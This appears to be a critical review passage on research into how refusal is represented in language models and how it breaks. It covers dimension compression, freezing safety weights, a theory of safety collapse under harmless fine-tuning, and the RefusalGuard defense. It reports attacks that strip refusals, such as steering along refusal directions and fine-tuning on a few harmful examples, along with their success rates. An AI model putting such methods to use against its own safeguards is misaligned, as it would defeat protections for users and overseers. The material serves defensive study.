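Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for harm and one for math, and two outputs. The safety update adds 3 to the first output for each unit of harm, and the math update adds 3 to the same output for each unit of math. Both updates have the same output direction, so their overlap is 1 and no filter on output directions can separate them. But on harmful prompts, only the safety update changes the output, so an experimenter who compared activations on those prompts would find a single direction.

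The overlap score could also miss a single important direction. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.024. If they share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the overlap rises only to about 0.034, even if that direction controls all refusals.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a given model, which they call local control, but they argue that this doesn't imply a safety-specific subspace that remains stable through further training. Their evidence against such a subspace is directly relevant to defenses that filter weight updates. It is less relevant to how much of the network refusal uses, because a behavior can use only a few parts of the network even if other behaviors use them too.

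Neither team ran the same removal test before and after safety training. Pan and colleagues' effective rank describes the change made by training, and the size of that change may differ from how much of the network the behavior occupies.

### Can training change the footprint on purpose?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, tried to make refusal harder to control by giving the model fewer dimensions. They suspected that wide models represent abstract ideas as single directions, which attackers can exploit. They found that linear probes detected positive and negative emotions more accurately in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions, though wider models also tend to be larger and better trained.

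Three chat models were modified in two ways. One method compresses the vectors that a single attention head in each layer uses to decide which tokens to attend to. The other inserts a bottleneck early in the network that reduces the residual stream to fewer dimensions and then expands it again. In Llama 2 7B, the bottleneck has 2,048 dimensions, half the model's width. The modified models and an unmodified control then received further training on refusals.

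The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused when the researchers steered it away from refusal. The figures for the trained versions are averages over five runs.

| Model | Original, no steering | Original, steered | Control for heads | Compressed heads | Control for bottleneck | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 3% | 66% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92% | 41% | 37% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
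| Qwen2 7B | 99% | 11% | 14% | 89% | 8% | 23% |

This experiment meets most of the criteria. The controls matter because extra training alone restored more than half of the refusals in Llama. Compression restored additional refusals, and the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs, except with the bottleneck in Qwen. In Llama, the bottleneck model and its control each had a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

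The models with compressed heads did very badly on database queries, dialogue summaries and school math, while the bottleneck models stayed close to the originals' performance.

The experiment measures resistance to one kind of steering. Teo and colleagues plotted activations along their two main components and found that safe and unsafe prompts no longer formed separate groups. They suggest that the model may now encode safety nonlinearly. But the groups could still be separate along a third component, and a direction can control a behavior even if activations vary little along it. Searching both the modified model and its control for the smallest set of directions that stops refusal would show whether the footprint had changed.

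Their theory doesn't settle this either. It gives an upper limit on how flexible a linear classifier can be:

limit ∝ √(number of dimensions / number of examples)

Halving the dimensions lowers the limit by about 29%. That makes a steering direction harder to find in principle, but it doesn't show that refusal spreads over more directions. Compressing an attention head, the method that worked most consistently, leaves the residual stream at its full width, so the formula may not apply to it.

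Disabling a model's most important refusal neurons during training, as in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, should raise the number of neurons an attacker has to disable to stop refusals. But the number that take part in refusal, another measure of the footprint, could stay the same if the backup neurons were already active.

### Freezing the safety weights

If a footprint contains every weight that refusal depends on, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat that scored highest on refusals and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after fine-tuning.

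| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the smallest set of weights had no effect, even though that set was more than three times the size of the 3% region whose removal disables refusal. Freezing 67% of the weights helped after 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. The difference between 94% and 89% could be noise, since there were only 100 test prompts.

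The benefit at 10 examples may come from freezing two thirds of the weights, which limits how much the model can change in the same number of steps, rather than from protecting safety weights in particular. Freezing a random 67% of the weights would distinguish the two explanations, as would checking how well each version learned the Alpaca task.

Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its answering signal, and on a harmful request the refusal signal is 4 and the answering signal is 1. Freezing the weights behind the refusal signal keeps it at 4, but ordinary training on helpful answers can still raise the answering signal to 5, so the model answers. A removal test on the original model would correctly identify the weights behind the refusal signal but couldn't predict this failure.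 Ponkshe and colleagues cite a second study in which freezing safety-related weights also failed to preserve safety.

The result is therefore evidence against using a removal footprint to predict what survives. But it comes from one model, and the identified weights may not include all the relevant ones.

### Why harmless training might reach safety weights

Freezing weights fails partly because training can work around them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how training can also drift into sensitive directions that it initially avoids.

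Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, which is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. With d such directions and n weights, on average only d/n of a random update's squared length lies along them. For 100 directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million.

To measure sensitivity, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sharply a model's predictions change as its weights move in each direction. For a small weight change Δ,

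safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

For the theory to apply, safety must be sensitive to only a few directions, the new task's gradient must start out nearly at right angles to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the path of training toward them.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Safety is very sensitive to y and insensitive to x. The new task's loss is −x − xy, and both weights start at 0. At first, training increases only x. As x grows, increasing y also lowers the loss, so y starts to rise too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The damage to safety grows with y², and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

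Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for early training. It explains how a filter that blocks the sensitive directions only at the start could fail later, and why a collapse can look sudden even when the underlying change is smooth. The result depends on the curvature condition, which they did not measure because measuring it takes too much computation for large models.

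Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated. But if each reply contributes one gradient, the estimate can't have more than 100 nonzero directions for any model. Matrices like F also tend to have a few dominant directions in most neural networks, so it would be useful to compare this estimate with one from answers about cooking.

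They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which applies the safety-loss formula to the actual change in weights. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the harmless datasets from those that damaged safety. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions selected because they resembled harmful data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm.

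For updates in the same direction, the score grows with the square of the update's length, so some of its success may come from detecting large updates. Computing the score also requires the fine-tuned weights, which limits its value as a warning before training.

The results vary widely, although the paper describes the damage as unavoidable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 math problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42 but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on either math or dialogue summaries, slightly below its original score. If the theory is right, its conditions don't hold equally in every model.

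The theory predicts that later training damages safety faster when safety is concentrated in a few very sensitive directions, which would link footprint to fragility. Testing this would require giving the same later training to several models with different footprints. The published comparison used different datasets but the same two models throughout.

### Holding refusal geometry fixed

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked refusal directions while safety was breaking down. They extracted a cone of refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned the model on just 10 harmful examples, and extracted the cone again at later points. They measured how far it had turned:

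drift = 1 − average cosine between matched directions of the two subspaces

If one refusal direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the drift is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

As training went on, drift rose, harmful prompts activated the original cone less strongly, and the model answered more harmful requests. Of the results here, this comes closest to measuring a footprint before and after training. But both cones were given the same number of dimensions, so the comparison shows that refusal's directions moved but can't show whether refusal came to need more of them. Interpreting the drift also requires two baselines. One is the drift after an equal amount of harmless training, and the other is the difference between two cones extracted from the same model with different prompts.

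Their method, RefusalGuard, freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. It penalizes any part of an edit that lies in the original refusal subspace:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the edit's part in the refusal subspace)²

If the refusal direction is (1, 0), an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 9λ, while an edit of (0, 4) has none. Similar edits without the penalty broke refusal, which suggests that the penalty helps preserve it.

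The table compares the method with ordinary LoRA and two other defenses, Circuit Breaker and RepBend, after the same 10 harmful examples. The columns for the highest harm score show the share of replies rated 5 out of 5.

| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench attacks that succeeded | AdvBench, highest harm score | DirectHarm4 attacks that succeeded | DirectHarm4, highest harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
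| LoRA | 71% | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23% | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| RepBend | 12% | 28% | 11% | 27% |
| RefusalGuard | 1% | 21% | 2% | 33% |

RefusalGuard almost completely preserved refusal as measured by attack success, but the harm scores are hard to reconcile with that. If only 1% of attacks succeeded, 21% of replies shouldn't have received the highest harm score. The 21% doesn't look like a misprint, since a mix of 21% fives and 79% ones gives about the reported average of 1.85. On DirectHarm4, RefusalGuard's harm scores were worse than RepBend's. Gemma 2 9B shows the same pattern. RefusalGuard beat LoRA on both measures, but its lead over the other defenses depends on which measure is right.

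RefusalGuard also scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower than LoRA on tests of math, general instructions and reasoning. A strong penalty might protect refusal by preventing the model from learning much. Penalizing a random subspace of the same size would show whether the choice of refusal directions matters. The published stress test stops at 10 harmful examples. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the protection that freezing gave after 10 examples had almost disappeared after 50.
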